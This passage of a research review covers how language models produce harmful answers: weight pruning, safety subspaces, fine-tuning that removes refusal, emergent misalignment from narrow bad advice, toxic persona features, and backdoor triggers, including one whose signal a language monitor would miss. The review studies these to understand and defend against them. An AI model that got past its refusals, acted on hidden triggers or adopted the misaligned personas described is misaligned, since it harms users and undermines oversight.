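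In the same test, the best settings cut harm by 92 to 97 per cent on held-out AdvBench requests, which resemble those used to choose the weights. Harm fell less on the other collection, which suggests that the chosen weights are only partly responsible for harmful answers, or that some of them are specific to AdvBench-style requests.

### Whether different harms share weights

Whichever kind of harm the researchers used to choose weights, pruning those weights substantially reduced harmful answers of the other kinds. They left out requests that belonged to both the kind used to choose the weights and the kind tested, such as one for malware that steals personal data. If each kind had its own weights, pruning the weights for malware would not reduce hate speech. The sets of weights for different harms also overlapped more with one another than with a set chosen for answering trivia questions.

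These weights might support any text of a kind that the model has learned to refuse, whether or not it is harmful. A test with harmless questions about personal finance, a subject on which models also learn to refuse some requests, provides some evidence for this. The pruned Llama refused 70.1 per cent of these questions, up from 2.3 per cent before pruning. The pruned Qwen models still answered most of them, but apologised first in 73.0 per cent of cases (14B) and 45.9 per cent (32B). The original Qwen models never did this.

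### Controls and side effects

Pruning a similar number of random weights changed neither harmful answers nor general abilities, so the number of weights pruned does not explain the effect. However, this control is easy to pass because most individual weights in models this large matter very little.

In a stricter control, pruning the weights ranked just below the chosen ones also reduced harmful answers, but by less, and the gap grew with the strength of the attack and the size of the model. In Llama, where the gap was modest, pruning the lower-ranked weights did more damage to instruction following. The weights that support harmful answers are therefore not sharply separated from the rest. Pruning the top-ranked weights reduces harm with less damage to the model's other abilities, but the weights ranked just below them also contribute to harmful answers.

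The third control was factual recall, which B-TAP could not separate from other abilities. Pruning the weights that support recall reduced harmful answers roughly in proportion to the loss of facts. But a useful harmful answer contains facts, and StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific answers, so harm scores should fall when a model loses facts. A narrower ability, such as writing legal letters, would be a better comparison. The researchers accept that other abilities may turn out to be separable.

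Pruning moderately lowered scores on standard tests. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell from 68 to 64 per cent in Llama and from 69 to 65 per cent in Qwen 14B. Average accuracy on a group of reasoning tests fell by 5 and 4 points respectively. These tests would not have revealed the change in answers about personal finance.

### How separability grows during training

Base models can already write harmful text. In the prefill attack, the base version of Llama scored 0.66 before pruning, slightly more than the assistant's 0.58. But pruning reduced harm less in the base model. With a drop of at most 5 points on TriviaQA, the largest reduction was 47.5 per cent, compared with 92.2 per cent in the assistant.

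Orgad and colleagues studied when this difference arises using OLMo-3 7B, whose developers have released versions from successive stages of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harm achieved with a drop of at most 10 points on TriviaQA. The last column shows results from the prefill attack and counts warnings as refusals.

| Stage of training | Prefill attack | Refusal also disabled | Refusals before and after pruning |
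|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47.1% | – | 33% → 8% |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | – | 45% → 13% |
| Training on longer texts | 77.6% | – | 50% → 50% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% | 46% → 96% |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 98.0% | 94.1% | 79% → 99% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% | 87% → 98% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning made the model refuse almost always, but most of the reduction in harm disappeared once Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal, so the pruned weights had mainly been suppressing refusal. After DPO, pruning reduced harm almost as much with refusal disabled as with it enabled. They infer that training first adds a refusal gate and later concentrates the production of harmful answers in a small set of weights.

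Mistral 7B Instruct, which had instruction training but no explicit safety training, fits this account. With refusal disabled, pruning reduced harm by only 39.7 per cent for the same performance loss. The base versions of Qwen 14B and 32B fit it less well. In the prefill attack, pruning reduced their harm scores by over 93 per cent with a performance loss of at most 5 points, about the same as in the assistants. These base models already refused 48 and 40 per cent of the time, perhaps because their pretraining data included examples from assistants. The researchers disabled refusal only in the assistants, so these results do not show whether the separation in the Qwen base models goes beyond refusal.

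The comparison between stages has other weaknesses. OLMo answered only 33 to 45 per cent of the trivia questions correctly before pruning, so a loss of 10 points is a large share of its correct answers. With the loss limited to 5 points, the reduction without refusal was 83.1 per cent after DPO and 72.8 per cent after reinforcement learning, still well above the 38.5 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. The comparison also relies on a single training run, in which the data and the objective changed together. Orgad and colleagues say that a more controlled study is needed to establish whether DPO itself causes the separation.

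These results are evidence against the idea that post-training created the ability to write harmful answers. They suggest that it reorganised an ability the base model already had, either by making that ability depend more on a few weights or by making other abilities depend less on them. Either change would make harmful answers easier to remove. Setting the same weights to zero in the base model would help to separate these explanations. If the base model could still write harmful answers without those weights but the assistant could not, post-training would have made the weights necessary.

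This reorganisation is compatible with the earlier finding that DPO reduces toxic language through tiny changes to about half of all neurons. Pruning identifies which weights the finished model needs for harmful answers, and many small changes during training can still leave it dependent on a few weights.

### Recognising harm without producing it

The pruned models could still recognise and explain harm, although their new tendency to refuse made this hard to measure. When the researchers asked why a request was harmful, the pruned Llama and Qwen 14B refused to explain at least 99 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore supplied the beginning of the reply, and obtained these results:

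| Ability | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests identified as harmful | 99% → 100% | 99% → 90% |
| Harmless requests identified as harmless | 98% → 68% | 100% → 88% |
| Quality of explanations, from 1 to 5 | 4.6 → 4.2 | 5.0 → 3.9 |
| Harmfulness of answers, from 0 to 1 | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |

Orgad and colleagues describe recognition and explanation as largely preserved. This is fair compared with the collapse in harmful answers, but the pruned Llama wrongly labelled about a third of harmless requests as harmful. Pruning seems to have made the model more likely to label requests as harmful, as well as less able to write harmful text.

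The researchers also pruned weights that support refusal. This made the models answer harmful requests, but it damaged their explanations of harm. After the more aggressive pruning, Qwen 14B attributed the harm in a request about pirating software to the ambiguity of the phrase "pirate software". Refusing and explaining therefore depend on each other more than either depends on the weights for harmful answers. The two abilities shared few of their most important weights, so counting shared weights would not have revealed this dependence.

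Refusal and harmful answers also differ in where their weights lie. Pruning refusal weights in only five to seven consecutive layers disabled refusal as effectively as pruning them throughout the model. No such narrow band worked for harmful answers. In Llama, reproducing the full effect required pruning weights in half the layers, and in the Qwen models even half was not enough. The method for removing refusal prunes about 2,600 times as many weights as B-TAP, so harmful answers depend on far fewer weights than refusal does, spread over more layers. The claim that harmful answers have a "distinct mechanism" is therefore about which weights matter, and does not imply that harmful text arises in a single place in the model.

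Fine-tuning gives further evidence that the knowledge survives pruning. After training on 30 harmful examples, the pruned models again gave harmful answers, with StrongREJECT scores often only a little below those of unpruned models given the same training. So few examples cannot have taught them the facts about every subject in the test. But the recovery was incomplete. When another language model rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious user, the unpruned models had a median score of 9 out of 10, and the pruned models received many more scores between 1 and 4. For example, when asked to design a tool for generating fake reviews, the unpruned Llama wrote a technical specification, while the pruned one wrote a sentence describing what such a tool would do.

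### The search for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They asked whether safety training changes a model's weights along directions that have little to do with its other abilities. If it did, developers could preserve safety by keeping later fine-tuning away from those directions. They studied five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

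For each weight matrix, the researchers calculated the change made by post-training:

Δ = W_aligned − W_base

They then used singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the change lies along them. If the columns of U are the top k directions, the matrix

P = UUᵀ

projects any other change onto the subspace that they span. The researchers fine-tuned the aligned model again, on mathematics or on harmful answers, and called the new change D. Adding only PD to the aligned weights keeps the part of D inside the subspace, while adding D − PD keeps the part outside it.

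The subspace contained about the same share of the harmful change as of the mathematical one, whereas a subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful change. Changes inside it also had larger effects than changes of the same size along random directions, whatever the training data. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, keeping a quarter of the directions raised math accuracy from 0.47 to 0.53 after training on mathematics, compared with 0.50 for random directions. After harmful training, it raised the harm score from 1.55 to 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.65 for random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the directions are important for learning in general.

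They also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80 per cent mathematics and 20 per cent harmful answers, then removed the part of the change inside the subspace. Harm and mathematical ability fell together. Removing these directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, but it reduced harm no faster.

Some other subspace might still be specific to safety, so the researchers compared the main directions of different changes directly. Suppose the columns of A and B are perpendicular directions of length one, a in number for A and b for B. The overlap between the two subspaces is

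overlap = ‖AᵀB‖² / min(a, b)

where ‖AᵀB‖² is the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB. If each subspace has 10 directions and they share exactly 5, with the rest perpendicular, the overlap is 0.5. For random subspaces of this size in a space of 100 dimensions, it would be about 0.1. A shared safety subspace should make the changes from post-training and from harmful fine-tuning overlap most, since they affect safety in opposite ways. In every model, some other pair overlapped more. A repeat of the weight experiments with a model that the researchers had trained for safety using only DPO gave the same results.

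The internal states showed no evidence of a separate subspace either. States for harmful prompts overlapped with states for mathematical problems, sometimes more than with states for other harmful prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues acknowledge that this is compatible with the evidence for refusal directions. Their measure compares whole sets of directions, so a single direction with a large effect on refusal would barely change it. If two subspaces had 100 directions each and differed in only one, their overlap would be 0.99.

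### Whether the two findings conflict

The studies measure different things. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for directions that combine many weights, and ranked them by how far training had moved the weights along them. Orgad and colleagues selected individual weights by their estimated effect on harmful answers. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, and 0.0005 per cent of these is about 84. The kind of projection Ponkshe and colleagues used cannot isolate 84 scattered weights. Even if a direction lined up exactly with one row, the projection would keep or remove all 4,096 weights in that row.

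The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define the safety subspace by sensitivity instead. For a small change Δθ to the weights, the loss of safe behaviour is approximately

½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to changes in each direction. If F is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, a step of 0.1 costs 0.5 along the first but only 0.005 along the second. A large change along an insensitive direction could dominate the ranking that Ponkshe and colleagues used, while a small, damaging one went unnoticed.

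Springer and colleagues argue that safety depends on a few such sensitive directions, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can start out perpendicular to them and then curve towards them. Under their assumptions, movement into these directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage at least as fast as the fourth power, so doubling a short training run could do 16 times the damage. But the proof assumes that a few sensitive directions exist, so it cannot establish that they do.

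The gradients of the training loss, which show how the weights would change at the next step, also show a different pattern from the completed changes. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety at One Shot* that the gradients for safe answers lie mostly along a few directions, nearly opposite to the gradients for harmful ones. In Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples had raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 1.5 to 95.5 per cent. Training for ten epochs on a single refusal, chosen for its effect, reduced that share to zero. This quick recovery suggests that the harmful training had left most of what refusal needs intact. These results do not show that safety has directions of its own, because training a model to refuse and training it to comply push the probabilities of the same opening words in opposite directions.

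Researchers still disagree about how to describe the mechanism as a whole. Ponkshe and colleagues call safety "highly entangled" with general learning, while Orgad and colleagues call the mechanism for harmful answers distinct. B-TAP spares the weights that ordinary tasks need, so it can find a small specialised part even if most of the machinery is shared. The subspace method emphasises the largest changes, which are likely to serve many purposes. A model could therefore mainly reuse its general machinery to write harmful answers and still depend on a few weights that ordinary answers hardly need.

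Model size may also explain some of the difference. In the Qwen2.5 family, Orgad and colleagues could not separate harmful answers from general abilities at 1.5 billion parameters, and at 7 billion they could do so only with a significant tradeoff. Separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues tested no model above 7 billion, so their models may have been too small to show it clearly. But size cannot explain all of the difference, because B-TAP separated harmful answers well in OLMo-3 7B after DPO.

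## Misbehaviour taught by narrow fine-tuning

Researchers sometimes deliberately teach a model to misbehave, whereas developers do not intend their models to flatter users or answer harmful requests. These deliberately trained models are a good place to look for an added mechanism because the researchers know what the extra training contained and still have the model from before it. They can compare the two versions and copy internal signals between them.

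The most studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training on bad behaviour in one narrow field makes a model misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Flawed content alone does not explain the effect. *TAME* (2026) recounts that the same code largely failed to cause broad misbehaviour when the training examples placed it in an educational context.

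### What bad advice does to a model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

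Losing the effects of refusal training cannot be the main reason that fine-tuning on bad advice causes general misalignment. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. It showed no general misalignment at the start, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. However, the model had still learned to be a helpful assistant, and could have lost some of that.

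The misaligned model does not simply revert to the base model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, scored the harmlessness of the misaligned model's and the base model's answers to the same questions, and found that the scores correlated at only about 0.3. The original assistant's internal states on a question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in harmlessness afterwards. Where the misbehaviour appears therefore depends partly on how the model already represented the question.

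The effect also varies between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. It developed after the models mastered the narrow task, so stopping training early usually avoided it. Other researchers have produced it in models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, so how often it appears probably depends on the training data and on what counts as consistent.

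### Features that rise

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of the model's pretraining data. They applied it to the assistant before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts likely to draw out misaligned answers, and ranked each feature i by the change in its average activity:

Δᵢ = (average activity after) − (average activity before)

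They averaged this change over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. A large rise does not show that a feature causes misalignment, so they tested each one by steering, adding its direction to the original GPT-4o and checking for misaligned answers. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10 per cent of answers became incoherent. Adding any of the ten features that stood out made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

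The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was tenth in the ranking. In pretraining text, it responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters, and in conversations, to jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. It also rose when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, although those models did not yet give misaligned answers in the tests.

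Raising these features is enough to cause the failure, but that does not show that fine-tuning added them. Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many personas during pretraining, including malicious ones, and that training on bad advice strengthens the malicious ones because they make the training answers more probable. On their account, emergent misalignment reuses these existing personas, and it spreads to other fields because a persona covers more than one.

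Results from reinforcement learning fit the same explanation. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers. The reward was just a number, with no examples of malicious text, yet the model became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". The researchers infer that training may draw on something the model already represents.

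Features other than the toxic persona also drive the misbehaviour. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. Different training sets also increased the activation of different combinations of features. An autoencoder trained on pretraining text might have missed a feature created by fine-tuning.

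### Features that fall

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. Raising the activity of some of these features corrected the misaligned models' behaviour. Raising the one that had fallen furthest worked best, bringing both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested.

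This feature, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" feature, responds to explanatory web text written in a tone like ChatGPT's. In conversations it is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other feature is as active there. Steering towards it made answers clear, neutral and practical, while steering away from it made them whimsical and abstract. Many of the other features that repaired the models respond to advice or to answers in a question-and-answer format.

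Lowering many of the features that best repaired the fine-tuned model caused little misalignment in the original GPT-4o, so their fall during fine-tuning does not seem enough to explain the misalignment. By contrast, raising misaligned persona features made the original model misaligned, and lowering them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned model.

A simple model shows how this asymmetry can arise. Let T be the pull towards a toxic persona and A the pull towards the assistant persona, and suppose the model misbehaves whenever T is greater than A. The numbers are invented:

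| Model | T | A | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 5 | Good |
| Healthy, assistant persona lowered | 1 | 2 | Good |
| Healthy, toxic persona raised | 6 | 5 | Bad |
| Misaligned | 4 | 2 | Bad |
| Misaligned, assistant persona restored | 4 | 5 | Good |
| Misaligned, toxic persona lowered | 1 | 2 | Good |

Lowering the assistant persona (A) does no harm in the healthy model because there is little toxic influence for it to counteract. It does cause harm once fine-tuning on bad advice has raised the toxic persona (T). The toxic persona therefore produces the misbehaviour and the assistant persona protects against it, which is why OpenAI describes them as having distinct causal roles. A suppressed assistant persona and an active toxic persona can operate together, and a repair can target either.

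The way OpenAI chose the features makes the contrast more convincing. It picked the misaligned personas because they could make a healthy model misbehave, and lowering them also repaired a faulty one. It picked the assistant features because they could repair a faulty model, but many of them could not make a healthy one misbehave when tested in reverse.

The repair itself is weaker evidence that the fall contributed to the failure. OpenAI steered by a fixed amount, 0.4 times the typical length of the internal state, rather than returning the feature to its healthy level, so the steering may have overpowered the toxic persona without restoring a lost signal. One of the ten best features for repair responds to news of deaths and tragedies, a topic with no obvious connection to a suppressed assistant persona. Some of these features may work by pushing the model away from malice in general.

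Restoring a fine-tuned model's honesty can leave some of its misalignment in place. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Two methods of steering with an honesty direction taken from the original model raised the honesty score to 79.4 and 74.6 per cent, so the direction still worked, but 24.2 and 20.8 per cent of answers remained misaligned. Since the steered model was more honest than the original, lost honesty can explain only part of the misalignment.

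### Tracing the personas to web text

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, to exclude changes due to the field itself. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation were higher in the misaligned models, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity were lower.

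Of 126 risen features chosen by their descriptions, 25 caused misalignment when added to a healthy model. The strongest, a feature for harmful jailbreak personas in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 per cent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Features picked at random from the same list of risen features had almost no effect. Raising fallen features repaired models here too. In a Llama model, raising a feature for claims to be an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent.

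How strongly a feature could cause misalignment did not predict how well lowering it would reduce misalignment. In Qwen and Gemma 2, lowering the feature with the strongest effect did not consistently correct the models' behaviour across fields. A feature can be sufficient to make an aligned model misbehave even if fine-tuning caused the misbehaviour through a different feature.

Vetter and colleagues then looked for the kind of text that could have taught the models these features. The models' pretraining data is not public, so they ranked a million web documents from an open collection by how strongly each activated 23 of the features that cause misalignment. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This ranking does not prove that such documents created the features.

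Training on these documents might cause misalignment if they carry the relevant personas. Vetter and colleagues turned each document into an answer by cleaning up the text, while keeping its content and tone, and adding a matching question. At most 4.6 per cent of the trained models' answers were misaligned, and in that case 32 per cent were incoherent. They then had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers from the same documents. Training on these pairs produced up to 10.8 per cent misaligned answers, with only 5 per cent incoherent. In Gemma 3, such pairs produced up to 10.4 per cent misaligned answers, while new pairs based on random documents produced only 4.0 per cent at the same learning rate, so the content mattered as well as the form.

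Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning adds a connection between the assistant's role and a persona that already exists from pretraining. This connection would be much like the link between herbs and chocolate in Lindsey and colleagues' recipe example. Vetter and colleagues' method could not confirm this, because it detects changes in existing features and misses features that form during fine-tuning.

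Researchers still disagree about the role of human-written text. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange. The most upvoted and most downvoted answers both caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted ones caused more. These texts were already in question-and-answer format, which may matter more than whether a model wrote them. But the misalignment from highly rated answers suggests that some of the effect comes from fine-tuning in general.

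### Whether the personas themselves deteriorate

The persona explanation assumes that the model still has its full range of characters and has moved towards a bad one. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) propose that the mechanisms for representing characters also deteriorate. They asked models to play 100 ordinary characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. They asked each question ten times.

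Training on insecure code made the ratings more extreme. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19 per cent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Its answers also became less stable, with repeated ratings differing by at least four points for none of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement before fine-tuning, 2 after secure code and 109 after insecure code. Across four models, a measure of consistency fell by an average of 75 per cent after insecure code and 60 per cent after secure code, so most of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself.

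To look for a matching internal change, Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions and measured how many directions its internal states varied along. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the amounts of variation along perpendicular directions, the participation ratio is

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The participation ratio (PR) is 4 when four directions have equal variation, and 1.6 when their variation is 3, 1, 0 and 0. Moving every character equally far towards a toxic persona would leave the PR unchanged. In the final layer, fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the PR by 10.5 per cent, about 7 percentage points more than fine-tuning on secure code did. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a percentage point.

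This would be a third kind of damage, in which the computation is degraded rather than blocked or outcompeted. The evidence is correlational, with one training run per condition, and the Qwen model became much less coherent after both kinds of training. The collapse also cannot have destroyed the assistant persona, because raising one assistant feature repaired the model's answers. Costa and Vicente accept that a shift towards a bad character and a loss of detail among characters can occur together.

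### Shared directions, heads and weights

If different kinds of bad advice strengthen the same existing machinery, separately trained models should change in similar ways. According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned independently of one another had similar directions for misalignment, and used these directions to suppress misbehaviour across models.

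Haseeb and Tahir asked whether the models also share components. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5 3B, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights. For each version, they found a misalignment direction by subtracting its average state for good answers from its average state for bad ones. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's state along that direction.

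Of 368 heads tested, three ranked in the top five in all three versions. By chance, one would expect practically no such overlap. Replacing each version's top five heads' output with the original model's output gave these percentages of misaligned answers:

| Training | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
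| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. When Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' output from one fine-tuned model into another, it recovered on average between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for bad answers.

The results come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, and all three versions started from the same model. A head's output also depends on its input, so these heads may pass on a difference that arose in earlier layers. The experiment identifies a common route for the misbehaviour, but the weight changes that cause it may be elsewhere.

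Orgad and colleagues offer more direct evidence that this route existed before fine-tuning. They collected bad advice from a fine-tuned model, used their pruning method, B-TAP, to find the weights that supported it, and removed those weights from the original model before fine-tuning it. The pruned model still learned to give bad advice in the chosen field, but it showed much less misalignment elsewhere. In most cases, removing weights chosen with one kind of bad advice also reduced the spread of misalignment from another. Removing random weights or the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce the spread, so emergent misalignment depends on a different set.

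These weights were in place before the fine-tuning began, so the fine-tuning cannot have built the whole mechanism. The result does not show what the weights originally did. They might encode a persona, or they might be the easiest to adjust when a model learns something broad.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning tends to produce misalignment by strengthening certain features, but can also produce it in other ways. The paper's method penalises the model during fine-tuning for strengthening a fixed set of features that control misalignment. This reduced misalignment by up to 95 per cent across six fields while the models still learned their tasks. The misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers.

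### Copying seventeen heads from the clean model

A small experiment by a single researcher in 2026 found another asymmetry. It used a version of Qwen2.5 7B with a LoRA adapter that made it give bad medical advice. The researcher divided the model into 784 attention heads and 224 MLP slices, then searched for a set of these components that would make the advice safe if their outputs were replaced with the clean model's. The resulting set consisted of 17 heads in layers 12 to 19.

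Another language model judged the answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which model had written them:

| Model | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned, 17 heads copied from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Fine-tuned, three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |

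The direction in the fourth row is the average difference between the two models' internal states on medical questions. Removing it helped a little. Adding it to the clean model lowered the model's preference for safe options in a multiple-choice test from 25.1 to −0.2, but it did not install the fault, since 9 of 15 written answers were still safe and only 2 were unsafe. Adding a random direction of the same size left 12 safe and 1 unsafe, so most of the harm came from disturbing the model.

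The researcher thinks fine-tuning added no new circuitry, which would explain why no compact signal could induce the fault. Two observations support this. The parts of the model that the LoRA addition changed most were not the parts that affected the advice. A crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models at once, found no feature unique to the faulty model. On this reading, the safe behaviour survived in the frozen weights, but the effect of fine-tuning outweighed it.

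This goes further than the data allows. The repair used 17 heads and the injection used one direction, so the two tests differ in method as well as in whether they remove or add the fault. A fair comparison would copy the same 17 heads from the faulty model into the clean one, but the researcher did not run that test. The crosscoder's best feature also had almost no effect on the advice, so the crosscoder may have failed to find a new feature because the method is weak. The LoRA addition must be the source of the fault because nothing else in the model changed, and the heads presumably pass on its effects.

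The experiment was also small, with one training run for each of two models and at most 36 questions. In the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, copying 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean version. The questions were all medical, so the experiment tested the advice that the training taught, not its spread to other subjects. That may help explain why its direction failed where Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature succeeded. Wang and colleagues also chose their feature from 1,000 candidates for its power to cause misbehaviour, while an average difference includes anything that separates the two models.

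### How easily good behaviour returns

Wang and colleagues also repaired a misaligned GPT-4o by training it further. The model had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code, and only 120 examples of secure code made it almost fully aligned again. When it was trained on 120 examples of correct health advice instead, 0.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned. So few examples could not have taught the model good conduct from scratch, which suggests that most of what it requires had survived the training on insecure code.

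Fast recovery is also compatible with a small added mechanism, and the repair may not have removed all of what the model learned. With longer training, the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Models that pass ordinary tests after this kind of repair can also misbehave again when a prompt resembles the original bad examples. The broad persona and the narrow habit are therefore at least partly separate, and the habit is more likely to be something that training added.

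### Readable traces of the training

Narrow fine-tuning does add something measurable to a model. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their internal states at each of the first five tokens. Even on these texts, the average difference indicated what the model had been fine-tuned on. When they added this difference to the internal states of the model trained on financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about high-growth stocks.

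Given these results and allowed up to five questions per model, GPT-5 identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 per cent of the models. Without the internal differences, it succeeded in only 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues explain the trace as overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its training loss by leaning towards baking all the time. To test this, they replaced only the part of the fine-tuned state that lay along the difference. If δ̂ is that direction, with length one, the new state is

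h_new = h_tuned − (δ̂·h_tuned)δ̂ + (δ̂·h_original)δ̂

In models trained on false facts, removing the bias made the fine-tuning texts harder to predict. In two of the three models tested, it also made ordinary text easier to predict. In those two, the bias therefore helped the model predict the fine-tuning texts and slightly harmed its prediction of other text, which is close to what the added-mechanism account requires. But the added part is only a constant push towards concepts the model already had, and it involves no computation of its own.

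The trace also raises doubts about how far studies of narrow fine-tuning apply to ordinary assistants. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though it sometimes weakened learning, and broad training for conversation left little or no trace. Six of the 33 models were examples of emergent misalignment. Mechanisms in such models may be stronger and easier to find than those that ordinary post-training produces.

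### What a backdoor trigger does inside a model

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model is trained to show only when a secret trigger appears. Backdoors are a promising place to look for an added mechanism, because training on ordinary text would not teach a model to treat an arbitrary phrase as a command.

The clearest internal studies use Gaperon, a family of English and French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. During pretraining, its developers planted harmless backdoors that make the model switch from English to French or German after certain three-word Latin phrases. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared prompts containing a real trigger with prompts containing a fake one of the same length. They copied the outputs of attention heads between the two kinds of prompt to find the ten heads that contributed most to the switch.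 They separately found the ten heads that contributed most when the preceding text was already in the target language and contained no trigger.

They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both lists by the number in either. Two lists of ten that share n heads have an index of

J = n / (20 − n)

The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so three to six of the ten heads were in both lists. Chance would give less than 0.01. The head that ranked highest in both lists also tended to write similar output in the two situations. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over existing language components rather than forming a new circuit.

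However, between four and seven of the ten heads were not shared. The model must recognise the trigger phrase before it can switch language, and Lasnier and colleagues found that this happens within the first quarter of its layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced this step in the 8B model. About ten heads across four layers combine the trigger's tokens into a signal at the last position, and no single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a part of the internal state that the model does not ordinarily use to process language identity, so a monitor that checks those layers for signs of French would miss it.

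In the last step, according to *LLM Forensics* (2026), the MLP in the final layer reads this signal and raises the logits of French words. The paper treats the backdoor as an example of a trigger activating machinery that the model already has. That describes the output well, since the model could already write French, but it fits the beginning less well. Recognising one Latin phrase and carrying the result along a separate path serve no other known purpose, so this part is closer to a truly added mechanism than anything found in the studies of emergent misalignment.

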